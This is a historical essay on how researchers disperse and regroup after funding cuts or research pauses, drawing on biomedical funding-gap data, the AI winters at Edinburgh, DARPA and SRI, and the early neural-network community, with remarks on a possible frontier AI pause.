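# Where researchers go when funding is cut or research is paused, and how quickly they regroup

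## What happens to researchers when funding or permission stops?

Research can lose its funding or permission before the work is finished, as when a funder declines to renew a programme, a government forbids a class of experiment, or a company suspends its own project. Papers and equipment usually survive the stoppage, but the researchers may leave, and where they go partly determines whether the field can later resume where it left off. Dispersal is the movement of researchers out of a team or line of work after its funding or permission stops. Regrouping is the return of enough people and know-how for a team or field to work at its former level.

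Speech recognition is an early example from artificial intelligence. In 1971 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. According to the US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA then ended the programme without the follow-on it had intended, amid a dispute over whether the results met the goals. IBM and other firms kept working on the problem. When DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984, many of the same institutions took part again, including Carnegie Mellon University and MIT. The institutions had regrouped after roughly eight years, but the list of participating institutions doesn't show how many of the original researchers were still there.

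### Five outcomes

A researcher whose funding or permission ends can wait in place, change subject, change employer, emigrate or leave research.

Researchers can most easily wait out an interruption when their salaries do not depend on the missing money. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) followed the staff of US biomedical laboratories whose main federal grant lapsed for more than 30 days before renewal. Faculty members, who mostly hold long-term university contracts, showed no measurable change in where they worked.

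Researchers who change subject may take up a new problem, or they may relabel their work, continuing much the same research under another field's name to keep funding or standing. The National Research Council mentions a mild case. "Expert systems", programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, disappointed some buyers in the 1980s, and a number of users began calling the same technology "knowledge-based systems" because the old name raised expectations too high.

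James and Janet Baker worked on speech recognition as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975 and moved to an Exxon subsidiary in 1979. Exxon left the speech business less than three years later, and the Bakers, with few alternatives, founded their own company, Dragon Systems. By 1986 DARPA was paying for their work again.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that many scientists moved to the West after the Soviet Union broke up. It also reports that unemployed weapons scientists never left in large numbers for hostile states, which Western governments had feared would buy their skills.

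Those who leave research altogether are often the youngest. In the biomedical study, some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers dropped out of US employment because of a funding gap, and 96% of them published less afterwards. The outcomes overlap, since many of these trainees had also left the country, and a person who waits one year may emigrate the next.

### Funding downturns and pauses

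A funding downturn is a fall in the money for a field while the work stays legal, so anyone who finds another source of money can carry on. A pause is a deliberate halt to a defined kind of research or development, whether voluntary or imposed. Researchers may or may not be paid during a pause. For example, a company that suspends its own training runs, as some AI companies did in 2026, can keep paying the people who ran them.

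In a downturn, researchers lose their salaries but are still allowed to do their research. In a pause, they may still be paid but have to stop working on it. That would plausibly keep a laboratory technician who has rent to pay from leaving, but frustrate a scientist who took the job to work on a particular problem. Evidence about one kind of stoppage is therefore only a limited guide to the other.

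The best-known funding downturns in AI are the two AI winters, when funding and interest fell sharply. The first came in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill's sceptical 1973 survey of the field for a British research council. The second began in the late 1980s with the collapse of the market for LISP machines, expensive computers designed for AI programming. However, National Research Council figures show US federal spending on AI research still rising from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

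### Four conditions that affect who stays

Whether pay continues matters first because small laboratories spend most of their money on salaries. Tham and colleagues cite a median biomedical laboratory with one main grant that spent $13,900 a month on labour and $900 on outside suppliers. When the grant lapses, such a laboratory can cut almost nothing except staff. Laboratories with two or more such grants could move salaries from one grant to another, and their staff showed no effect from a funding gap.

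Researchers also need to know whether they can continue the work elsewhere. When the Bakers finished their doctorates, IBM was one of the few organisations attempting large-vocabulary continuous speech recognition, and they went there. If a halt applies to only one employer or country, researchers can move to another to continue their work. A halt that applies everywhere removes that reason to move, but none of the reasons to change subject.

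In the biomedical data, funding gaps of more than 90 days had no stronger effects than gaps of one to three months. Tham and colleagues take this to mean that universities cannot bridge even a short gap. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that people decide early whether to leave, because on the day the grant expires nobody in the laboratory knows when, or whether, the money will come. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had already started another job by the time the funding arrived. Another described a union contract that required the university to warn staff six months ahead if funding was not yet secure, so people might leave to avoid a gap that never happened.

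It also matters whether other employers are bidding for the staff. Demand for the biomedical staff was evidently weak, since those who stayed in US employment after a gap earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Demand is much stronger in frontier AI, the development of the most capable general models. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites press reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025. The reported offers went to a handful of people, so we can infer little from them about ordinary engineers. But they do suggest that continued pay, which would have kept most of the biomedical technicians, may not be enough to keep a researcher whom a rival wants.

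### Tacit knowledge and the value of a team

Much of what a research team knows is not in its papers and files, so hiring replacements is not enough to recover from dispersal. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Scientists deliberately conceal some of this knowledge, omit some because journals have no room for it, and never mention some habits because they do not recognise them as important.

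The classic study, Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), examines how laboratories learned to build a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members and those of the North American laboratories they had learned from. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. People passed on the skill through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff. Even the inventors did not fully understand which details mattered. One laboratory could not manage the fine machining it believed the electrodes needed, while an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

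Collins's later case shows how long such a gap can last. A group at Moscow State University reported for about 20 years that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly. Western laboratories, including Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow, could not reproduce the result. In 1998 the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow and a Russian physicist spent a week in Glasgow, but they still could not reproduce it. He returned in the summer of 1999, and they succeeded after another week, with about 90 hours in the laboratory. The Glasgow physicists say they mainly learned patience from him. He would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a result. Collins claims only that missing tacit knowledge explains some of the delay. Distrust of Soviet results and doubts about the crystals also played a part.

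*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, a later programme would in some ways have to reinvent it. Their newspaper essay *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* points to the Soviet programme, which had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy but still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original had taken. The comparison overstates the role of skill, because part of that time went on producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed at two American weapons laboratories insisted that simulation programs of up to a million lines had not replaced human judgement. Designers have an interest in thinking so, though they were also the people best placed to know.

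Researchers can recover tacit knowledge, but it takes time and equipment. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers whose centrifuges kept destroying themselves until they worked out that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor. Nobody had told them about gloves, and they lost a number of machines and probably some weeks finding out by trial and error. Researchers who restart a field after a stoppage also have an advantage over the original inventors, because they know the thing can be done.

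A scattered team may lose value even if each member's skills stay intact. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) uses the term team-specific capital for skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within a particular collaboration. It measures this capital by studying US patent inventors who lost a co-inventor aged 60 or younger, using 4,714 such deaths. Eight years later, the survivors earned 4% less than similar inventors who had not lost a co-inventor, and their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower. Other colleagues at the same firm showed no comparable fall, and the effect was largest where the two inventors had worked together closely. The value seemed to build up over successive joint projects rather than come from a lucky match at the start. An employer who hires a team's members one at a time, into different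 groups, therefore gets less than the team's full value. The loss from dispersal may be smaller than the loss from a death, since living colleagues can work together again.

Where researchers go also determines who can use what they know. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms acquire know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that already have it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the people behind large language models, describes their network as small and dense, and treats moves between organisations as one way knowledge spread through the industry. On that account, a team loses a researcher whenever she leaves for another employer, but the field loses her only if she moves to a different line of work.

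### Brain drain and the difficulty of counting

Researchers can leave the country, which is called external brain drain, or leave science for other work in the same country, which is called internal brain drain. The distinction matters for regrouping because an emigrant who still does research keeps her skills current and may come back or collaborate from abroad, while a physicist who has spent ten years in banking may be much harder to bring back to research, despite living nearby.

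Researchers who leave are hard to count. A laboratory's staff list may include people who have stopped doing research, or who come in once a month while earning a living elsewhere, so a stable list can conceal heavy losses. National employment records can overstate losses, because anyone who emigrates disappears from them. They also show a person's employer rather than their work, so they barely distinguish a chemist at a drug company from one who now sells software.

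Tham and colleagues could not tell from US tax records whether people without American earnings were unemployed or working abroad, so they checked the 2020 census. They found that about half of those whom a funding gap had pushed out of US employment were probably living abroad. Among trainees, the share was 70%. Publication records, which also cover work done abroad, showed that 87% of the whole group were publishing less than before. These records are a reasonable way to track academic biologists, but they would work poorly for researchers who join companies that don't publish their results.

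A count of departures after a funding cut also includes many people who would have left anyway, because their postdoctoral contracts ended or they graduated. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by comparing the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose there are two groups of 100 researchers, and one group's laboratories have a funding gap. The table gives invented numbers for how many people in each group have no job in the country.

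| | Before the gap | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with a gap | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Laboratories without a gap | 4 | 12 | +8 |

The best estimate of the gap's effect is 3 losses, which is the 11 in the affected laboratories minus the 8 in the comparison group. Counting only the affected laboratories would attribute all 11 losses to the gap, and comparing the two groups only at the end would put the effect at 4.

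In laboratories with continuous funding, the share of staff with no US job rose from 4.2% the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after it. A gap in funding added about 3 percentage points. Some of the staff who left after a gap would have left later anyway. They were at first 5 percentage points less likely to work at a US university than staff in continuously funded laboratories, but the difference disappeared within two years as staff in those laboratories left too.

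The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the funding gap, which can't be observed directly. That assumption is fairly plausible here because the two groups had followed similar trends before the gap, and every grant in the study was eventually renewed, so the study isn't comparing successful laboratories with failed ones.

The effect of a stoppage is harder to measure when it hits a whole field at once, because no similar group is left untouched. An AI winter or the collapse of Soviet science can be compared with what happened in another country or a neighbouring discipline, but those differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the stoppage. Counts of who left therefore include an unknown number of people who would have left anyway.

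## Where did AI researchers go during the two AI winters?

In the late 1960s the University of Edinburgh was one of the few places doing AI research, along with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had started the group in a flat in 1963. In 1966 the university expanded it into a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, with a large grant from the Science Research Council, a public funder of British university science. Richard Gregory, a psychologist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in memory, joined him from Cambridge.

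Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* describes how Edinburgh's three leading AI scientists disagreed from the outset about what their research was for. Michie wanted to work out how to design intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models that would explain human thought. They also competed for computer time, according to Bushell (2025) in *Brain boxes*. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, partly because of these disputes and partly because the Medical Research Council had given him money for a laboratory of his own. He had been chairing the department, and the question of who would take over his administrative work caused more friction. His departure came three years before the Lighthill report, which is usually blamed for the group's breakup.

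### The Lighthill report and the staff at Edinburgh

Accounts differ on why the Science Research Council asked Lighthill, who had no background in AI, to review the field. Howe says the council was reacting to discord among senior staff at Edinburgh. Bushell says it doubted that AI was delivering what researchers had promised and worried about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main British centre, wanted. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented the review as independent. These explanations are compatible, since the discord at Edinburgh would hardly have reassured a council that already had doubts about an expensive field.

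Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He dismissed the work meant to connect them, most of which he took to be about building robots. The council published his survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Michie defended his department and asked for more money for computers. Longuet-Higgins largely agreed with Lighthill.

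The university then held its own review, which recommended in 1974 that AI research continue, but in a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning (using computers to prove theorems and draw logical conclusions). Michie got a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins resigned and went to Sussex. The table shows what happened to some of the staff.

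| Researcher | Where they went | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Gregory | Bristol, 1970 | Left before the report, with new funding |
| Christopher Longuet-Higgins | Sussex, 1974 | Sided with Lighthill; resigned during the reorganisation |
| Donald Michie | Separate Edinburgh unit, 1974 | Co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983 |
| Alan Bundy | Stayed in the department | Research assistant from 1971, lecturer from 1975 |
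| Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin | Computer science at Edinburgh, 1979 | Joined a group working on the theory of computation |
| Stephen Salter | Wave power | Had worked on the department's robot |

Longuet-Higgins could move easily because the Royal Society funded his professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988. A cut in council grants could take away his assistants and equipment but not his salary. Bushell thinks Longuet-Higgins's refusal to defend the department probably hastened the move. He stayed in AI research at Sussex, where he worked on computer vision. Geoffrey Hinton, one of his doctoral students at Edinburgh, later became a leading neural-network researcher.

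Burstall and Plotkin only moved to another department. In 1987 they and Robin Milner founded Edinburgh's Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science, according to Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*. Howe gives no reason for their move. They may have wanted a department with better prospects, but they worked on the theory of computation and would have had good intellectual reasons to go anyway. Their move would not appear as a loss in a national count, even though they were two of the AI department's strongest people.

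Several members of the group went to the United States. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had written a program at Edinburgh that proved theorems about other programs, both left in 1973. Boyer went to SRI, a contract research institute in California, and Moore to Xerox's new research centre nearby. Both were Americans near the start of their careers, and they might well have gone home even without the report. They later resumed their collaboration there. Harry Barrow, from the robot team, also went to SRI. Robert Kowalski, another member of Meltzer's group, moved to Imperial College London. Most of these moves were to other research posts, and Edinburgh's difficulties were probably only part of the reason for them.

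### What continued

In *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, Williams, Galanos and Yang call the years after the report a lean time, but the department produced some of its best-known work then. David Warren and colleagues wrote a fast, robust version of Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. Bundy's group used it to write a program that solved school mechanics problems written in English. Howe's group studied how children learned mathematics by programming a small motorised "turtle".

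Even robotics, which Lighthill had singled out, did not stop at once. Freddy II, a robot that could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble them into a toy, ran from 1973 to 1976. Robin Popplestone, Pat Ambler and a colleague then developed RAPT, a language for telling a robot what to do with objects rather than how to move each joint. RAPT was less ambitious than building an intelligent machine, and closer to the industrial automation that Lighthill liked.

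Teaching helped protect the department. Agar quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who found that AI's concentration on research had made it unpopular with departments that carried heavy teaching loads. The new department started an undergraduate course in 1974–75 and another in 1978–79, and by 1982 it offered a joint degree with linguistics. Its staff had to develop the syllabuses from their own research. These courses gave the department a claim on funds that did not come from the research council, because a university that cares little for AI research may still need someone to teach its students. In a pause, maintaining products could similarly occupy some of a frontier AI developer's staff.

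### Was British AI dismantled?

The usual story that Lighthill's report led the government to dismantle British AI is partly true. Bushell says funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics that lasted a decade. Williams and colleagues report that by 1979 the Edinburgh department had only four academic staff.

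Neither Howe nor Bushell gives a figure for the money lost. Howe also doesn't say how many academic staff there were in 1973, so we can't tell how far the number fell. The count of four excludes Michie's unit and, apparently, the research assistants and students who did much of the work. It also comes from the year Burstall and Plotkin changed departments, which may account for part of the fall. The later Edinburgh histories rely heavily on Howe's, so their agreement with him doesn't independently confirm his account.

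Lighthill denied that his report had done any harm. In a 1982 letter that Agar found in his papers, he attributed the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins to internal difficulties and claimed that the reorganisation after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He was right about Gregory and at least partly right about Longuet-Higgins. But he was defending his own work, and the claim that Edinburgh flourished is hard to accept. That same year, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of the Edinburgh department's staff and facilities. Needham was not an obvious partisan for AI, since he had written in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill.

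Most of the famous departures were due to the quarrels, but the cuts are probably why so few people replaced those who left. A department that can't hire shrinks as people move or retire, and it also loses the young researchers who would have joined but took up something else. Nobody can name those young researchers, so histories based on individual careers will understate how many people the field lost during the winter.

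### Recovery under the Alvey programme

Funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a British government scheme that paid companies and universities to work together on advanced computing. The programme was a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for AI, which had drawn on Edinburgh's Prolog. Work that a few people had continued through the winter therefore indirectly helped to bring back the funding.

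According to Howe, the department's academic staff then rose from 4 to 15. Alvey also paid for a five-year project on speech recognition, run with linguists and cognitive scientists. Howe launched a separate institute to help companies apply AI, which employed about twenty technical staff over its first decade and broke even from the start. A new master's degree in knowledge-based systems produced 40 to 50 graduates a year, many of whom joined the department's roughly 60 doctoral students.

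The department had regrouped about ten years after the report, measured by its number of posts, but its founders did not return. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins had built careers elsewhere, Meltzer had retired, and Michie had become a marginal figure before moving to Glasgow. Less senior people who had stayed, such as Howe and Bundy, provided continuity. Bundy went from research assistant to professor of automated reasoning at the same university, according to Archives of IT, a project that records careers in British computing.

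Those who stayed also made it possible to use the new money quickly, because they had courses, software and research students ready when it arrived. This example is only a limited guide to frontier AI, since the department started with four people and needed only eleven more to reach its new size. A company replacing several hundred experienced engineers would have a much harder task, though it could also pay much more.

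### DARPA and the American laboratories in the 1970s

American AI research depended mainly on DARPA for funding, and until the end of the 1960s the agency let a few favoured laboratories choose their own problems. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a direct and apparent military use. That year Lawrence Roberts took over DARPA's computing office and gave AI its own budget lines, so managers had to justify each one. The laboratories had to send interim reports and show tangible results.

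The British Lighthill report added to the pressure, although its influence in the United States is disputed. The AI researcher Saul Amarel denied that it had any effect there. The Defense Department set up a panel that included some leading AI researchers to examine DARPA's programme. George Heilmeier, who later became DARPA's director, used the panel's findings. DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a definite military purpose.

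The cuts were also narrower than the term "AI winter" suggests. The National Research Council found that under Roberts the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". Researchers there complained mainly about losing the freedom to choose problems. SRI suffered more because it had committed itself to robotics, most famously with Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements.

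SRI's staff mostly changed subject first, and some changed employer later. After work on Shakey ended in 1972, members of the group turned to factory automation and to expert systems, including Prospector, a program that advised geologists on where to look for minerals. Charles Rosen, who had founded the group, left in 1978 to start a company selling machine vision to factories. Peter Hart, one of Shakey's designers, left in 1980 to set up an AI laboratory at Fairchild, a semiconductor company, and Barrow joined him there. Nils Nilsson stayed until the mid-1980s and then went to Stanford. These departures came six years or more after Shakey ended, which suggests that rising demand from industry drew people away and that losing the robot money did not by itself drive them out.

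The Bakers left Carnegie Mellon for IBM before DARPA ended its speech programme, which is further evidence that cuts were not the only reason researchers moved. Victor Lesser, who had worked on one of the programme's systems, moved to the University of Massachusetts in 1977. Raj Reddy, who led Carnegie Mellon's speech work, stayed and in 1979 became the first director of its Robotics Institute, which had money from the manufacturer Westinghouse.

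DARPA also tried to save some of what the speech teams had learned. Although a study of the finished programme would be cheap, Marvin Denicoff, at the Office of Naval Research, still had to persuade Robert Kahn of DARPA to pay for it. The plan was to spend a year or two visiting all the sites and writing down what had worked, what had failed and what remained unsolved. The resulting reports appeared in 1979 and 1980. They could not have captured the teams' tacit knowledge, but they probably recorded many failures that would never have reached a journal.

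MIT's AI laboratory lost more people to the boom that followed than to the cuts. Its programmers had built specialised LISP machines, and around 1980 two groups of them founded rival companies to sell them. The larger company, Symbolics, hired most of the laboratory's system programmers. Richard Stallman, who stayed, later said that the remaining community could no longer maintain itself. The laboratory still had its funding, but it could not match an employer that offered better pay and a share in the company for the same work.

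Public money returned on a large scale in 1983, when DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion over ten years. About 60% of it went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors doing software or AI research, more than 20 were established defence companies. So someone trained in a university laboratory in the 1970s could return to government-funded AI in the 1980s by working for a company.

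### Who lost their jobs in the second winter?

The second winter hit companies harder than universities. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, could do most of what a LISP machine did for much less money, and the market for LISP machines collapsed. Many customers had bought the machines to run expert systems, but a small change in knowledge or working practice could make these programs useless.

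Many of the people who designed LISP machines moved into general software. Daniel Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, left in 1988 to help found Object Design, a database company. David Moon, another co-founder, went to Apple and worked on a new programming language. Guy Steele had worked at Thinking Machines, a parallel computer company that also came out of MIT's AI laboratory. It went bankrupt in 1994, and that year he joined Sun, where he helped write the specification of the Java programming language. The National Research Council lists Java among the languages that LISP influenced, so some of the skills remained useful even though the product had failed.

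These men designed languages and operating systems, skills they could use in almost any software company. Expert-system builders with narrower training may not have done as well. We know about the founders' later careers but hardly anything about those of their sales staff, technicians and junior programmers.

Some expert-system companies carried on. Gensym, founded in 1986 by a graduate of MIT's AI laboratory, built a substantial business. A survey cited by the National Research Council put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million in 1997, with more than 12,000 systems in use. This was much less than promoters had hoped, but it was enough to keep many people employed in symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit rules and logical representations.

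University researchers could seek money elsewhere. Between 1987 and 1988, DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million, but agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so the federal total barely changed. Some researchers could presumably switch funders without changing subject, although budget totals don't show whether the same people received the money. DARPA's decline continued into the 1990s, when its budget for basic information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

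### Relabelling

Some users called expert systems "knowledge-based systems", a milder name. In Britain, this was also the term for work that combined AI methods with computer science and engineering. Howe presents the term as describing a new kind of applied work, which it partly did, but it was also useful to people who had to apply for money a few years after Lighthill had questioned whether AI was a coherent field.

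Longuet-Higgins coined "cognitive science" in his reply to Lighthill, as a name for research that used computers to understand the mind. He had always thought AI mattered mainly for what it could teach us about the brain, so he was not simply disguising his work. The name lasted, and in 1985 an interdisciplinary school he had founded at Edinburgh became the Centre for Cognitive Science. Its researchers studied language and thought, often by building computer models, though the department did not have "artificial intelligence" in its title.

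In the United States, much AI work ended up inside products that weren't sold as AI. Some of the researchers on Microsoft's Lumiere project had been students at Stanford, where they built probabilistic models of what pilots and flight engineers were trying to do, with support from NASA. From 1993, they worked on a similar problem at Microsoft, using similar methods to guess when computer users needed help. This work became the basis of the assistant in Office 97.

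Patents also show that companies kept paying people to work on AI during a period that many histories describe as a winter. The number granted in the United States for AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996. Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the rise.

Relabelling makes dispersal look worse than it is, because a count of people who call themselves AI researchers leaves out those who continue similar work under another name. It could also be a problem for any future pause in frontier AI. A regulator who has forbidden the work would object to its continuing under another name, though a funder who has lost faith in a field rarely does. Researchers would have less room to relabel their work if the pause defined what was forbidden by something measurable, such as the amount of computing used, rather than by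 title, which would be easy to change.

### From speech recognition to finance

The best-known departure from research in this period was from a successful group, Frederick Jelinek's speech recognition team at IBM. The team used statistics from large collections of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow the ones before it, rather than writing rules of grammar. They later used similar methods for translation. In 1993 two senior members, Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, left for Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm that used statistical models to trade. Stephen and Vincent Della Pietra, who had worked with them on translation, followed. Jelinek also left IBM that year, but he went to Johns Hopkins University and stayed in speech research.

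IBM was losing a great deal of money, which must have made an outside offer more attractive, but it had not stopped its speech research and nobody had forbidden the work. Renaissance wanted people who could find weak patterns in large amounts of noisy data, and the IBM researchers were unusually good at that. Brown and Mercer later ran the firm together and did not return to language research.

IBM still released ViaVoice, a program for dictating continuous speech, in 1997, after a crash development effort and within weeks of a rival product from the Bakers' company. The loss of four leading people did not end the work, because other members of the group had stayed and other laboratories had taken up its published methods. Nobody can say what the four would have achieved in language research if they had stayed.

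This case resembles frontier AI more closely than Edinburgh does, because the researchers left a secure employer and had skills that a rich industry outside their field wanted. Finance could similarly draw people away from frontier AI developers during a long pause. But Renaissance hired a handful of people, and an industry that recruits a few exceptional mathematicians could not absorb the staff of several large companies at once.

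### The commonest outcome

In both winters, the researchers whose careers we can follow most often changed employers, usually moving to another university or an industrial laboratory. The next most common outcome was staying where they were. Some changed subject, often to a related one, and several went abroad. Few of those named in the histories left research.

That ranking is weak evidence about researchers who never became prominent, because historians write about those who did. A research assistant who lost a grant in 1974 and became a schoolteacher is unlikely to appear in their books. The one useful headcount, the rise from 4 to 15 at Edinburgh, covers a single department and leaves out everyone without an academic post. Budgets and patents show that work continued, but not who did it. The histories of AI contain the least information about trainees, who were especially likely to drop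 out in the biomedical study.

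## How did a small neural-network community survive?

Neural networks learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Most American researchers in the field left it in the mid-1960s, well before the first AI winter. A few people elsewhere carried on through the 1970s. The field boomed in the late 1980s, fell out of favour again in the mid-1990s, and has supplied the main methods of frontier AI since about 2012.

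Three American groups led the field in the early 1960s. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built a machine called the perceptron, mainly with money from the Office of Naval Research. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford, built one called Madaline. Charles Rosen's group at SRI, which later built the robot Shakey, had one called Minos. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) traces how these groups broke up, largely from interviews Olazaran held in 1989 with people who had worked on the machines or paid for them.

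### Why the first groups broke up

All three groups faced the same technical problem. A unit in one of these machines multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. When the machine gives a wrong answer, a simple rule changes the weights. Rosenblatt had shown that his rule would always find the right weights if any existed, but for some tasks none do.

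Suppose a unit with two inputs, weights *a* and *b*, and threshold *t* should fire when exactly one input is on. It must fire for either input alone, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. It must not fire when both are off, so *t* ≥ 0. But then *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

Researchers knew by 1961 that putting another unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but they lacked a reliable rule for training networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

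Widrow changed subject without leaving Stanford. The training rule that he and his student Marcian Hoff had devised in 1959 worked extremely well for a single unit, which was what engineers needed. Widrow used it in antennas that automatically became less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, applied similar methods to modems and to removing echoes from long-distance calls. Hoff went to Intel, where he won credit for inventing the microprocessor. Both men did well out of leaving the field, and the technique they had developed for neural networks spread through the telephone system as adaptive filtering.

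The SRI researchers changed subject together. When the money for Minos was running out, Rosen gathered 15 to 25 people, who met once or twice a week for three or four months to choose a new project. They settled on a mobile robot. Rosen then spent up to two years persuading DARPA to pay for it, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. None of the group knew LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, so they hired Bertram Raphael from MIT to teach them. Richard Duda and Peter Hart stayed closer to the old subject and published a widely used textbook on pattern classification in 1973. Most of the team stayed at SRI through these years, but almost all of them left neural-network research.

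Rosenblatt did not give up. He wanted his last perceptron, Tobermory, to see, hear and speak, but he never found the money to build on the scale he had in mind. The Office of Naval Research could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while DARPA, which could spend millions, had chosen symbolic AI. Because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War, he also never obtained a security clearance.

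A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss of grants that had once brought Rosenblatt hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Marvin Denicoff, of the Office of Naval Research, remembered that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before then. Both may be right, since the colleague was talking about existing grants and Denicoff about attempts to expand them. The perceptron project ended when Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

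### Did Minsky and Papert cause the exodus?

The familiar explanation for the collapse is *Perceptrons*, a book that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published in 1969. They proved that simple perceptrons could not do certain tasks efficiently. For example, a perceptron could tell whether a figure was in one piece only if some of its units looked at a larger part of the picture as the picture grew. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to several trainable layers was sterile.

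The book came out too late to explain most of the departures. Nils Nilsson dated SRI's loss of interest to 1965 or 1966, and Hart, who joined in 1966, found that the group had already turned to computer programs. Widrow was publishing on adaptive antennas by 1967. Of the three groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on neural networks in 1969. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) found similar timing in citation records, with symbolic AI pulling ahead by the mid-1960s.

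The interviews are imperfect evidence. People were recalling decisions more than twenty years old, when neural networks were fashionable again and few would have wanted to admit that a book had frightened them off. Widrow thought Hoff had left for Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel did not exist until 1968. Still, the dates of the publications and the Shakey project support the general order of events.

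Minsky could have encouraged researchers to leave the field even without the book. He had argued against perceptrons since the late 1950s, had taught Raphael, and had consulted for SRI. Rosen complained that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced SRI's decision, and treats the book as a last push when the field was already in crisis.

The book may have done more to deter newcomers and funders. David Rumelhart, a psychologist who would later help lead the revival, read it around 1970 alongside another of Minsky's books, on symbolic methods. He taught courses on both but based his own work on the symbolic one. Stephen Grossberg, who was working on neural networks at the time, complained of Minsky and Papert's "dampening effects" on the field. Papert later argued in *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert) that people had read the book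 as proof that neural networks were dead, though it had proved much less.

This exodus is an imperfect guide to a pause, because many of the researchers left when they ran out of ideas. Researchers at a frontier AI developer would be stopping work that was going well, so they would have more reason to wait for permission to resume.

### Who carried on in the 1970s?

Most of the people who continued neural-network research worked outside AI departments, and few had any connection to the three groups that broke up. The table lists five of the best known.

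| Researcher | Where they worked in the 1970s | What they worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Grossberg | Mathematics at MIT, then Boston University | Theories of how the brain learns without a teacher |
| Teuvo Kohonen | Technical physics at Helsinki University of Technology | Associative memory |
| Shun-ichi Amari | Mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo | Mathematics of nerve networks |
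| Kunihiko Fukushima | Research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster | Models of the visual system |
| James Anderson | Psychology at Brown University | Human memory |

Associative memory is memory that can retrieve a whole item from part of it, as people do when a few notes remind them of a tune. It was a respectable topic in psychology regardless of what AI researchers thought of perceptrons, and the people studying it didn't need to compete for DARPA's AI budget. Some of them may have chosen carefully how to describe their work, but most of this wasn't relabelling, because they had never presented themselves as AI researchers.

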